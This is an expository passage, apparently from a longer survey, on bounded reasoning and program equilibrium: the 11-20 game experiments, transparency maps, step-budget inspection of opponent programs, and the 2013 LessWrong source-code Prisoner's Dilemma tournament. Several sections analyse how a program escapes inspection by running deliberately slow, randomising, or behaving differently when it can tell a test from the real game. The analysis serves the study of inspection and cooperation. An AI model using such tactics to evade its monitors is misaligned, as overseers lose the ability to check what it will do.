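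An unknown deadline makes slow projects risky. Suppose a proposer can get 30 from one step on its own problem and 40 from two. On the joint problem, it can get 10 from one step and 70 from two, after paying the other company. If it knows the deadline, it should choose its own problem when it has time for one step and the joint problem when it has time for two. If it doesn't know which deadline applies, it should start on the joint problem only if the chance of the early one is below 60%. As each possible deadline passes, the proposer updates the chances of the remaining ones and may switch problems.

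When the companies don't know who will propose, each wants both a good joint solution to offer and a good fallback in case it receives the offer. Larson and Sandholm prove that some of these games have only one equilibrium, in which both companies randomise what they compute.

### A limit on reasoning and a belief about the opponent's limit

The companies in Larson and Sandholm's work compute facts about delivery routes. A player can also reason about how the opponent reasons, and *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models how many steps of this reasoning the player takes.

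The main example is a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra tokens, and if the numbers are equal, each player gets 10 extra. A player who ignores the opponent chooses 20. A player who takes one step of reasoning sees that the opponent might choose 20 and that the best reply is 19. A second step leads to 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to itself.

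Let c(k) be the cost of the kth step of reasoning and v(k) its value to the player. The player stops after the first k steps for which c(k) ≤ v(k) but c(k + 1) > v(k + 1), and this k is its cognitive bound. Costs represent the player's ability, and values depend only on the game's payoffs.

The player looks only one step ahead, so it may stop before a costly step even when the steps after it cost little. Suppose the first three steps cost 1, 2 and 4, and every later step costs 1 because the player has noticed the pattern. If each step is worth 3, the player stops after two steps. If each is worth 4, it takes the third step and continues all the way to 11.

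A player's choice depends on both its own reasoning limit and how far it expects the opponent to reason. Suppose a player can take five steps. If it believes the opponent will take two and choose 18, it chooses 17. If it believes the opponent can take seven, it cannot follow the last two, so it reasons up to its own limit and chooses 15. Raising the player's limit would change its choice only in the second case.

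The player's best choice also depends on what it thinks the opponent believes about it. Suppose the player thinks the opponent can take three steps but expects the player to take only one. The opponent would then choose 18 rather than 17, so the player should choose 17 rather than 16.

### What the experiments found

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. They labelled half the students by field, as "math and sciences" or "humanities", and the other half as "high" or "low" according to their scores on a reasoning test. Each student played with bonuses of 20 and 80 tokens, at five euro cents per token, and received no feedback between games. The opponent came from the student's own group or the other group. In a third condition, the student played against a number that someone in the other group had chosen when playing a member of their own group. The table gives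 the average number chosen, pooling science students with high scorers and humanities students with low scorers.

| Opponent | Science/high, bonus 20 | Science/high, bonus 80 | Humanities/low, bonus 20 | Humanities/low, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Other group, playing among themselves | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

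The larger bonus lowered the average in every condition, as the model predicts, and all six differences were statistically significant. The evidence about beliefs is weaker. With the small bonus, science students and high scorers chose higher numbers against the other group, as if they expected it to reason less. The difference between the averages of 17.3 and 17.7 was significant only at the 10% level, but the difference between 17.3 and 18.0 was much clearer. With the large bonus there was no clear pattern, and the fall from 17.1 to 16.9 was significant but opposite to the prediction.

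The numbers do not measure ability directly, because humanities students and low scorers chose lower numbers on average. Acikgoz, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game*, also found that financial professionals chose lower numbers than students, although both groups scored similarly on a test of cognitive reflection. More reasoning did not always earn more. In Alaoui and Penta's data, 17 and 18 earned the most, while the equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly every condition.

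The first experiment could not show whether a student chose 17 because they could reason no further or because they expected the opponent to choose 18. To tell these apart, Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, gave 80 of the 120 students a tutorial on the game's logic, then had them play against people who had not received it. If a student had already understood enough and was only responding to beliefs about the opponent, the tutorial should make no difference. Alaoui and Penta also ran the test on 60 new students without labels.

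| Students | Opponent | Average change after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Science/high | Own group | −0.71 |
| Science/high | Other group | Not significant |
| Humanities/low | Own group | −0.85 |
| Humanities/low | Other group | −1.92 |
| Unlabelled | Unlabelled | Not significant |

The largest change came when students faced opponents they probably considered more sophisticated, which is where their own limits should matter most according to the model. The tutorial probably did not just draw students towards 11, the number it explained, because that would also have affected the unlabelled students, whose choices barely changed.

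A second test separated the effects of the two players' bonuses. The 60 unlabelled students played for the large bonus against numbers others had chosen when playing for the small one. Their numbers fell slightly (p = 0.054), which suggests the larger bonus made them reason further. When the opponents also played for the large bonus, the average fell by another 0.55 (p = 0.023), so students seem to have also considered their opponents' incentives. Among 40 students from the first experiment, raising only their own bonus lowered the average by 0.74 for science students and high scorers but had no clear effect on the others.

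These experiments are better evidence about people who write programs than about the programs. A program with a fixed step budget searches further when the stakes rise only if its author wrote it to do so. Its opponent can also read the budget in the code, whereas the students could only guess at each other's limits. But the distinction between a limit and a belief applies to programs too. Raising a program's budget from three steps to five gains nothing if the opponent's behaviour depends on only two.

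Like simulation games, the model leaves out conditional cooperation, because at each step the player looks for a best reply to a fixed move. In one version, Alaoui and Penta set the value of a step equal to the most a player could gain by changing its current move, across all the moves the opponent might make. In the running example, a player who starts by cooperating takes one step, worth 1, to defection and stops there because the next step is worth 0.

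### Valuing a step before taking it

To decide whether a reasoning step is worth the computation, a player needs to know something about what the step will reveal, but if it already knew exactly, it would not need to take the step.

Halpern and Pass allow for machine games in which the cost of running a machine depends on an unknown state of nature. The player then needs only probabilities for the running times. Larson and Sandholm obtain such probabilities by recording how an algorithm progressed on earlier problems. The companies in their model use this record to predict further progress on the current problem from the results so far.

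An inspector's programmer could do the same with earlier opponents. Suppose 50% of them moved within 1,000 steps, 10% took between 1,000 and 2,000, and the other 40% took between 2,000 and 3,000. Learning the move is worth 0.5 to the inspector, and every 1,000 steps reduce its payoff by 0.15. The first 1,000 steps are worth taking, since a 50% chance of learning the move is worth 0.25. If they produce no answer, the next 1,000 have a 20% chance of producing one, which is worth only 0.1. An inspector that considers only the next 1,000 steps therefore stops. But continuing until it learns the move would reduce its payoff by 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.27 on average, for a net gain of 0.23.

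The same problem arises in the signal example. A second signal either agrees with the first or cancels it, so by itself it never improves the guess. A player who compares the cost of one more signal with the immediate improvement stops after the first, however small that cost is.

Alaoui and Penta defend looking one step ahead by arguing that people cannot take account of what they have not yet thought about. Their theory says that people behave as if they compared costs with values. It does not require anyone to calculate v(k), and v(k) need not equal what the step really gains. Their later article, *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, works out which properties a person's decisions must have for this description to fit. This defence is reasonable for a theory of behaviour, but it does not help someone writing an inspector, which needs a rule it can follow.

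In a 2021 paper with the same title, Alaoui and Penta extend the model to a player who plans ahead. The player can take up to two steps, at costs c₁ and c₂. Let u₀ be its expected payoff if it does not reason at all. If the first step reveals I, let u(I) be the expected payoff from stopping there and w(I) the expected payoff after a second step, before subtracting its cost. The player takes the first step if

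Σ Pr(I) × max{w(I) − c₂, u(I)} − c₁ ≥ u₀.

Consider a player who has read one signal and can read up to two more, each of which reduces its payoff by 0.05. Stopping now gives an expected payoff of 0.7, not counting the deduction for the first signal. The second signal agrees with the first 58% of the time, and the player then stops with an 84.5% chance of being right. The other 42% of the time, the two signals cancel and the player reads a third, which gives 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The expected payoff from continuing is therefore 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.713, so the player should read the second signal. The same calculation shows that it should continue whenever the deduction per signal is below about 0.059.

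This avoids the trap, but the player must know in advance every result that each step could produce, assign probabilities to those results and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. This is easy for signals with a known accuracy but much harder for an unfamiliar program, because the player may not know what another 1,000 steps could reveal.

Planning also takes computation. In Larson and Sandholm's model with uncertain progress, the bound on the time needed to find the proposer's best plan grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the model doesn't count this time against the companies' payoffs. If it did, the companies would have to decide how long to plan, and then how long to spend on that decision.

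A program's author can avoid some of this by planning before submitting it, when no step budget applies. The finished program then needs only a short rule, such as "stop when one answer is two signals ahead" or "stop after 3,000 steps". But the author bases that rule on records of opponents who did not know it. Opponents who do know it could write programs just slow enough to outlast it.

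## Working out what a budget hides and which outcomes remain stable

To judge an inspection rule that opponents know about, we need to work out which programs the inspector can't tell apart and what a player could gain by swapping one for another.

### From an inspection to a transparency map

Duclaux and colleagues start with a finite set Σ of programs the players may submit, and both players know this set. Each program receives a belief, meaning a probability for each program in Σ, instead of its opponent's source code. For each program player 1 might submit, the transparency map τ₂ gives the belief that player 2's program receives, and τ₁ does the same for player 1's program. If the players submit π₁ and π₂, then π₁ runs on τ₁(π₂) and π₂ runs on τ₂(π₁).

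Full source access is one extreme, where τ(π) gives probability 1 to π itself. At the other extreme, τ gives the same belief for every program, so player 1's choice of program cannot affect player 2's move. Choosing a program then amounts to choosing a move in the original game.

A 1,000-step inspection of the three programs from the first section lies between these extremes. If the opponent is Fast Cooperator, the inspector becomes certain of it. If the opponent is Slow Cooperator or Slow Defector, the inspector forms the same belief in either case, perhaps assigning probability one half to each. Whatever the exact probabilities, the inspection hides which of the two slow programs the opponent is.

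Full source access is possible only because Σ leaves out most ways of reacting to an opponent. With eight programs, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a move to each possible opponent, and Σ contains at most eight of them. Adding the rest would create new opponents, and therefore more ways to react. Wärneryd (2009) proves in *Observable Strategies* that this process never ends. Given any set of strategies that each assign a move to every strategy in the set, we can define a new strategy that answers each strategy s with a move that s does not play against itself. The new strategy differs from every member of the set, so the set was incomplete. A modeller must therefore either restrict the strategies, as program games do, or let players see only which class the opponent's strategy belongs to, as Wärneryd does.

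### Changing a move without being seen

Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and every move x, there is a program ρ in Σ such that

- player 2's program receives the same belief from both, so τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that neither player randomises over programs or moves.

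For the proof, suppose π₁ and π₂ are in equilibrium and play a₁ and a₂. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives, and let x be a best reply to a₂ in the original game. By assumption, some program ρ looks the same as π₁ to player 2 and plays x when given μ. If player 1 submits ρ, player 2's program receives the same input and still plays a₂. Player 1 then gets u₁(x, a₂), the highest possible payoff against a₂. Since no switch is profitable in equilibrium, a₁ must already earn that much, so a₁ is a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2.

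Any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium under a limited computing budget, as it does under full source access. The players can submit programs that always play their equilibrium moves, and neither gains by switching programs because doing so can't change the other's move.

In the running example, both players defect in every pure equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If player 1 has them, the proof shows that player 1 defects in every pure equilibrium. Player 2 would then get 0 by cooperating and can get at least 1 from a program that always defects, so player 2 defects as well.

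With two possible moves, the theorem applies only if every group of programs that look alike contains at least two programs. With full source access, each group contains only one, so the theorem does not rule out cooperation between CliqueBots. Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as a practical case. If an inspector sees only how a program behaves on a list of test inputs, the program's author can change its behaviour on every other input without the inspector noticing. The tests deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish the real game from a test.

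### An exception when players randomise

The theorem covers only pure equilibria, as does Bagwell's result that slight noise destroys a leader's advantage. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium that preserves nearly all of the advantage when the noise is small.

Randomising can also restore some cooperation in a program game. In an example constructed with the running example's payoffs, a program sees only whether its opponent has label A or label B.

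| Program | Its own label | Move against A | Move against B | Probability of submitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | Cooperate | Defect | 1/3 |
| Q | A | Defect | Cooperate | 1/6 |
| R | B | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 |
| S | B | Defect | Defect | 1/2 |

Whatever the opponent's label, each label covers one program that cooperates with it and one that defects, so either player can deviate without being detected. Yet if both players use the probabilities in the last column, they are in equilibrium and average 1.5 each, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Program P earns 3 against P, 0 against Q and 1 against S, which averages 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Q and S also average 1.5, while R averages 0.5.

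The proof fails here because a player no longer knows which label its program will face. P and Q each defect against only one of the two labels. S defects against both, but switching from P to S changes the label that the opponent sees.

This exception disappears if every group of lookalikes contains a program that always defects. A player could then switch to that program without the opponent detecting it and gain 1 whenever its old program would have cooperated, so nobody would cooperate in any equilibrium, pure or mixed.

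### The three groups that a step budget creates

We can construct a transparency map from a step budget, though Duclaux and colleagues do not derive one this way. Two programs that each try to run the other fall into a regress, so we have the tournament's organiser run them instead. Every program takes a label as input and eventually outputs a move. The organiser first runs each program for up to 1,000 steps with "cooperates in time" as its input, and labels it "cooperates in time", "defects in time" or "timeout". In the game itself, each program receives its opponent's label and runs for as long as it needs.

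Two programs, Wary and Lenient, both move at once. Wary cooperates if its opponent's label is "cooperates in time" and defects otherwise. Lenient does the same, except that it also cooperates with an opponent labelled as timing out. Both cooperate in the organiser's test, so both carry the label "cooperates in time". The table shows what a player can earn against each.

| Label of the player's program | Moves it could make in the game | Highest payoff against Wary | Highest payoff against Lenient |
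|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in time | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defects in time | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Timeout | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 4 |

A program that plays against Wary or Lenient receives the same input in the game as it did in the test. If it is deterministic and finished the test, it must make the same move again. Only a program that timed out could make either move, so a player can change its move without the test detecting it only if its program times out.

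Two Wary programs earn 3 each and are in equilibrium, since no other program earns more than 3 against Wary. Two Lenient programs also earn 3 each, but either player could earn 4 by switching to a slow program that defects. The same deviation works against any program that cooperates after a timeout, so no such program can be part of an equilibrium with mutual cooperation.

We can also apply the theorem's proof to one group at a time. A player whose program times out can replace it with a slow program that defects, without changing how the opponent's program acts. So in a pure equilibrium, no program in the timeout group cooperates.

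Mutual cooperation in a pure equilibrium requires both programs to carry the label "cooperates in time". If player 2's program times out in the test, player 1's program receives "timeout" in the game, an input that the organiser never tested. Player 1 could then make its program defect on "timeout" without changing how it behaves in the test.

Wärneryd studied a similar game with two classes and no timeouts. The first class contains every strategy that cooperates with members of that class, and the second contains the rest. Players cannot distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperators, because both belong to the first class, but mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. Each player needs to know only how the other would treat a cooperator, and a timeout hides this.

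### Recognising the exact text

Comparing texts can identify a program that runs too slowly to finish within the budget. Checking whether two 500-character programs are identical takes around 500 comparisons, even if the programs run for a billion steps. This distinguishes the recognised program from the others that time out, so its author can't change it without being detected.

We can use this to repair BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for a limited time and defects after a timeout. CheckingBot does the following without help from an organiser.

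1. If the opponent's text is identical to its own, it cooperates.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent for up to 1,000 steps and copies its move.
3. If no move appears in time, it defects.

Two BudgetBots time out and get 1 each, but two CheckingBots recognise each other and get 3 each. Against a CheckingBot, a different program earns 3 if it cooperates in time and at most 1 otherwise, so two CheckingBots are in equilibrium if computation is free. They could run a million unrelated steps before moving and still cooperate.

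Recognition does not make it safe to cooperate after other timeouts. If step 3 were "cooperate", a slow defector with a different text would still earn 4. Recognition also doesn't help when the two programs differ by a single space. Each then gets 1, as two BudgetBots do.

CheckingBot cooperates with more programs than CliqueBot does, since it accepts any program that cooperates in time, but this makes its equilibrium less robust. If computation reduces payoffs even slightly, a player does better against CheckingBot by submitting Fast Cooperator, which skips the text comparison. CliqueBot would defect against a player who made that switch.

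### How much information eight programs need

Duclaux and colleagues computed what happens between the two extremes for eight programs. Two each have a fixed move, DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs, and the other four run their opponents against simple test programs. The payoffs are those of the running example minus 1, which does not affect the equilibria.

The beliefs depend on a measure d of how different two programs are. When the opponent submits π, the probability assigned to another program π′ is proportional to exp(−d(π, π′)/θ). A small θ concentrates the belief on the true program and similar ones, while a large θ spreads it almost evenly. Duclaux and colleagues used two versions of d. The behavioural version counts how many of the eight programs π and π′ treat differently. The syntactic version counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's,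 relative to the size of the larger program.

To compare the two measures, they calculate a transparency level t. Suppose all eight programs are equally likely, so that identifying the opponent takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Someone then sees one program drawn at random from the belief. If H is the average uncertainty that remains, in bits, then

t = 1 − H/3.

The draw reveals nothing about the opponent at t = 0 and identifies it at t = 1. At t = 0.48, the draw removes 1.44 of the 3 bits of uncertainty.

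Each program also has a caution parameter α. It works out how it would treat every program in its belief, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α. Suppose DupocBot assigns probability 0.6 to its opponent being another DupocBot, 0.25 to an unconditional cooperator and 0.15 to a defector. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.85, and it cooperates if α is 0.8 but not if α is 0.9. When it cooperates, a defector can exploit it, because the actual opponent may be the defector it considered unlikely. No defector could do this if DupocBot had full access to its opponent's source code.

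The table shows the lowest transparency at which Duclaux and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both players cooperate with certainty. They tested levels in steps of 0.01.

| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the behavioural measure and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency t = 0.47 is mutual defection. A cooperative equilibrium appears at t = 0.48 and remains at every higher level. With full caution, cooperation requires full transparency, because at any lower level the belief gives some probability to all eight programs, including the unconditional defector.

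Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level. To see which equilibrium players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At and above the thresholds in the table, every population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in defection, except in three narrow ranges under the behavioural measure, where they cycled without settling.

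These results assume that certificates of failed proof searches do not fit within the proof budget. If they do fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

The maps measure similarity between programs, and Duclaux and colleagues did not derive them from budgets, so a threshold of 0.48 does not mean an inspector needs to run or read 48% of its opponent's code. A step budget divides programs into sharp groups, and an author can choose to write a program that times out, but none of the eight programs can make itself harder to identify.

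The theorem about undetectable deviations does not explain the defection below the thresholds either. No two of the eight programs behave identically, so each produces a different belief at every transparency level above zero, and neither player has undetectable deviations. A program could be written to cooperate only when it receives the exact belief that its own text produces. Two such programs would effectively be CliqueBots and could sustain cooperation at any level above zero, as long as no other program produced the same belief. The eight programs cannot do this because they only add up probabilities. The thresholds therefore depend on both how much information these programs receive and how they use it.

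The amount of information an inspection provides can also be a poor guide to how well it separates cooperators from defectors. Suppose an inspection sorts eight equally likely programs into four pairs and identifies the pair but not the program. One of the three bits of uncertainty remains, so t is 2/3 however the programs are paired. The inspector can reward cooperators and punish defectors perfectly if both programs in each pair treat it the same way, but cannot do so at all if each pair contains one cooperator and one defector.

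*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) supports the same point with programs that observe only a number measuring how different they are from their opponent. For any strategies that give both players more than their minimax payoffs, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium, so observing one well-chosen number can be enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

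### Does a larger budget always help?

Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether the set of equilibrium outcomes always grows as transparency increases. More information can expose a deviation, but it also changes programs' inputs, and a program may defect in response.

In the simple case of the organiser's tournament, a longer test never destroys mutual cooperation. If the organiser increases the test from 1,000 steps to 2,000, two Wary programs remain in equilibrium, and programs that need 1,500 steps to decide can now cooperate too.

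Raising the limit on the players' own programs can destroy the equilibrium. Suppose the rules require every program to move within 1,000 steps. The 1,000-step test then never times out, and two Lenient programs are in equilibrium. If the organiser raises the players' limit to 3,000 steps but leaves the test at 1,000, Slow Defector becomes legal and earns 4 against Lenient. An organiser who gives players more computing time should therefore lengthen the test too.

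A larger budget can also harm players whose programs stay the same. For example, two CupodBots both defect when they can search far enough to prove that the other will defect.

The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* examines a puzzle in which extra computing power seems to leave an agent worse off. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always contains $1,000, and the agent may take either the closed box or both. An agent powerful enough to work out the prediction might treat the contents as settled and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

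The post works through two versions in which both sides search for proofs. One side searches Peano Arithmetic without a length limit. The other side has a limit but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.

- If the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the agent takes only that box. It takes the closed box and gets $1,000,000.
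- If the agent uses Peano Arithmetic, it takes both boxes. The predictor proves this in advance, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent with the longer search does worse, but it also has weaker axioms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger budget. A comment on the post adds that this agent cannot prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be the right choice for it.

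Precise inspection may matter less when a game is repeated. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study players who have some chance of understanding an opponent's intentions and who also observe signals of its play over many rounds. They prove a result similar to a folk theorem even when the information about intentions is weak. A one-shot program game has no later rounds in which players can respond to what they missed.

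### Choosing to be hard to read

An opponent, as well as the budget, can influence what an inspector learns. Kovařík and colleagues note that a player whose interests are entirely opposed to the inspector's may hide its program's details or obscure its design. A player who wants to be trusted may simplify the program or even help pay for the inspection. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that a subsidy could make inspection truly free, because the inspector would be tempted to do a careless job and keep part of the money.

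Whether a player benefits from being readable depends on the game. In the running example, a player facing Wary earns 3 with a readable program that cooperates and at most 1 with an unreadable one. In Matching Pennies, a player always loses if the inspector can read its move but can break even by being unpredictable, so it should hide its move no matter what the inspector does after a timeout.

An inspector can run a program even if its code is hard to read, so the program can hide its move only by running longer than the budget allows or by drawing random bits when the real game starts. A larger step budget counters only the first method.

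Deliberate delay works best when some honest programs are slow too. In the trust game between Alice and companies like Bobble, each side gets 25 if Alice trusts an honest company. If she trusts a defector, it gets 150 and she loses 100. Suppose inspection is free but limited to 1,000 steps. Of every 100 companies, 10 are honest but have slow programs, and the other 90 choose whichever program earns them the most.

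If Alice walked out after every timeout, none of the 90 companies would submit a slow program. Every program that timed out would then be honest, and Alice would do better by trusting them. But if she trusted every program that timed out, all 90 would submit slow defectors. In equilibrium, she trusts one timeout in six. A slow defector then earns an average of 150/6 = 25, the same as a program that cooperates in time.

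Alice is willing to randomise only if exactly 20% of the programs that time out are defectors, because trusting and walking out then both give her an average payoff of 0. Per 100 companies, that means 2.5 deliberately slow defectors alongside the 10 honest slow companies.

| Type of company | Number per 100 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in time | 87.5 | 25 |
| Honest but slow | 10 | about 4.2 |
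| Slow defector | 2.5 | 25 |

The honest slow companies suffer most of the loss, because Alice turns them away five times in six. Alice averages about 21.9 per company, compared with 25 if every company were honest and fast. If half of the honest slow companies sped up their programs, the number of slow defectors would also halve, to 1.25, because they would have fewer honest slow programs to hide among.

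## Testing budgeted programs against one another

The share of slow defectors in the last example depended on an assumed mix of companies. A designer who doesn't know what opponents will submit can collect some programs and play them against one another. A single opponent that exploits a design shows a weakness. But a test can't prove that two programs are in equilibrium, because equilibrium depends on every program a player might submit, and the test covers only those entered.

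### A tournament with a ten-second limit

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong, in which each program received its opponent's source code. Mennen's *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries. Each played every other entry once, and the program with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

A program had ten seconds to return a move. Mennen stopped any program that took longer and classed its result as "other", the same category as a crash. Its player scored as if it had cooperated, and the opponent scored as if it had faced a defector. With the running example's payoffs, a program that timed out would get 3 against a cooperator, who would get 0, and 0 against a defector, who would get 1. Defecting always scores 1 more than timing out, so no player gains by running out of time. A player also gains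 nothing by making its opponent time out, because it scores as if the opponent had defected.

Players could still exploit the rule, because a player competing for a single prize benefits when a rival loses points. Quinn's program cooperated with the unconditional cooperators, and against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice needed 18 seconds, so the opponent timed out and got 0. Quinn reasoned that such an opponent would have defected anyway, giving each of them 1.

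HonoreDB's program, which simulated its opponent twice, timed out against Quinn's and finished second to last with 23 points. Quinn's delaying trick may have backfired, because HonoreDB's program cooperated with another entry that defected in every game and might have cooperated with Quinn's too without the delay.

Several entries ran the opponent alongside a timer and defected if it took too long, which is also BudgetBot's fallback. Another entry, nshepperd's, was not slow but lost points because it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running other code.

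### Why random programs won

The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Luck played a large part in this result. Three entries behaved identically, always cooperating, yet scored 24, 26 and 28. That spread is almost as large as the five-point gap between first place and the three-way tie for fourth. A participant later reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

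| Entry | Behaviour | Tournament score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defects at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defects at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defects at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulates its opponent, with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Waits, then defects against most opponents | 33 | 37.08 |
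| Three unconditional cooperators | Always cooperate | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |

Quinn and selbram have the best averages. selbram wrote a version of Mimic that also checked whether its opponent was making meaningful use of the code it received. selbram expected many other Mimics and much mutual cooperation, but the program never cooperated in the original tournament. According to another participant in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, all but two of the entries that cooperated with selbram's program would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. The averages therefore show that defection scored well against entries that were bad at recognising it. They are much weaker evidence of how a careful inspector would do against other careful inspectors.

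Simulation was also less useful against opponents that randomized, since the simulated move and the real one came from separate draws. One participant suggested simulating each opponent ten times to detect randomness. The ten-second limit would have made this a poor way to inspect Quinn's program.

The prize changed the players' incentives as well. Suppose four programs play one another with the running example's payoffs. If A and B cooperate with each other and every other pair defects, A and B tie for first with 5 points each. If every pair cooperates except A and D, A scores 7 but loses to B and C, which score 9 each. A's player would therefore give up 2 points by preferring the first result for the prize.

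No entry played its own copy, which is the most important opponent for CliqueBot or DupocBot, so the tournament also couldn't show whether two copies of a program would cooperate.

### Counting equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues instead establish the result of every pairing among the eight programs described in the previous section, including each program against itself, and then compute all the equilibria. Three of the programs, DBot, EBot and OBot, come from Mennen's tournament.

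| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | The opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot, but cooperates with CooperateBot or a simple mimic |
| DupocBot | It finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
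| CupodBot | It finds no proof that the opponent defects against it |

With full source access, they find 21 extreme equilibria. Every other equilibrium is a blend of extreme equilibria from the same group. The payoffs below are converted to those of the running example.

| Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player | Programs the players submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 3 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
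| 1 | 11/18 | 2.5 | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot a third of the time |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. To see why, suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability q and DupocBot otherwise. An opponent who submits DefectBot gets 4 from CooperateBot and 1 from DupocBot, for an average of 1 + 3q. Cooperating would give the opponent 3, so defecting is better only if q exceeds 2/3. DupocBot must therefore make up at least a third of the mixture.

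TitForTatBot can do part of this job, since it also defects against DefectBot, but OBot exploits it. TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while OBot defects because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. If a player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DupocBot with probability 1/9, then DefectBot and OBot each earn 3 against the mixture. In a fully cooperative equilibrium, 1/9 is the lowest probability DupocBot can have.

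The count depends on which programs are on the list. Two TitForTatBots are not in equilibrium, because a player who switches to OBot earns 4. None of the other programs earns more than 3 against TitForTatBot, so without OBot the same pair would be an equilibrium. A designer who had not thought of OBot might conclude that TitForTatBot was safe.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Cooperation and defection are both possible in equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also ran their population simulations with full source access. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, each containing all eight programs in different proportions. Programs meet at random, and a program's share grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population average.

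All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together. DupocBot survived in every population, and its final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

As before, these results assume that certificates of failed proof searches do not fit within the proof budget. Here the assumption affects only DupocBot's games against DBot and EBot, in which it lets DupocBot exploit both opponents. If the certificates do fit, both pairings end in mutual cooperation, two more equilibria with partial cooperation appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

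Those 41 populations might have cooperated eventually. When DupocBot is rare among DefectBots and OBots, each player gets 1 in every game, except when two DupocBots meet and each gets 3. If DupocBot's share of the population is x, it averages 1 + 2x per game, and its share grows at a rate of about 2x². Growing from a tiny share x to a substantial one takes about 1/(2x) units of time. If the share has fallen to one in ten billion, this growth would take about five billion units, but the longest simulations ran for one billion.

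Adding CupodTrollBot and a counterpart aimed at DupocBot has a similar effect. The counterpart cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot scores 4 against it and DupocBot only 1. With both trolls added under the original assumption about certificates, 97.5% of populations reach full cooperation. Adding CIMCIC and one more program that searches for proofs of conditional statements brings the figure back to 100%.

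### Why nobody ran these games

A full proof search would take far too long, so instead of running the programs, Duclaux and colleagues proved what each pair would do. This removes the luck that affected Mennen's tournament, but the full set of results holds only above an unknown threshold, and it assumes the same k for every program and no penalty for computing time.

The eight programs always led to cooperation in the simulations, but the published pairings show that they can't sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if the budget is tiny. When k is too small to contain any proof, DupocBot always defects and CupodBot always cooperates, so the eight programs include two unconditional defectors and two unconditional cooperators. DefectBot then exploits the cooperators, OBot exploits TitForTatBot, and TitForTatBot exploits EBot.

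### Programs written by language models

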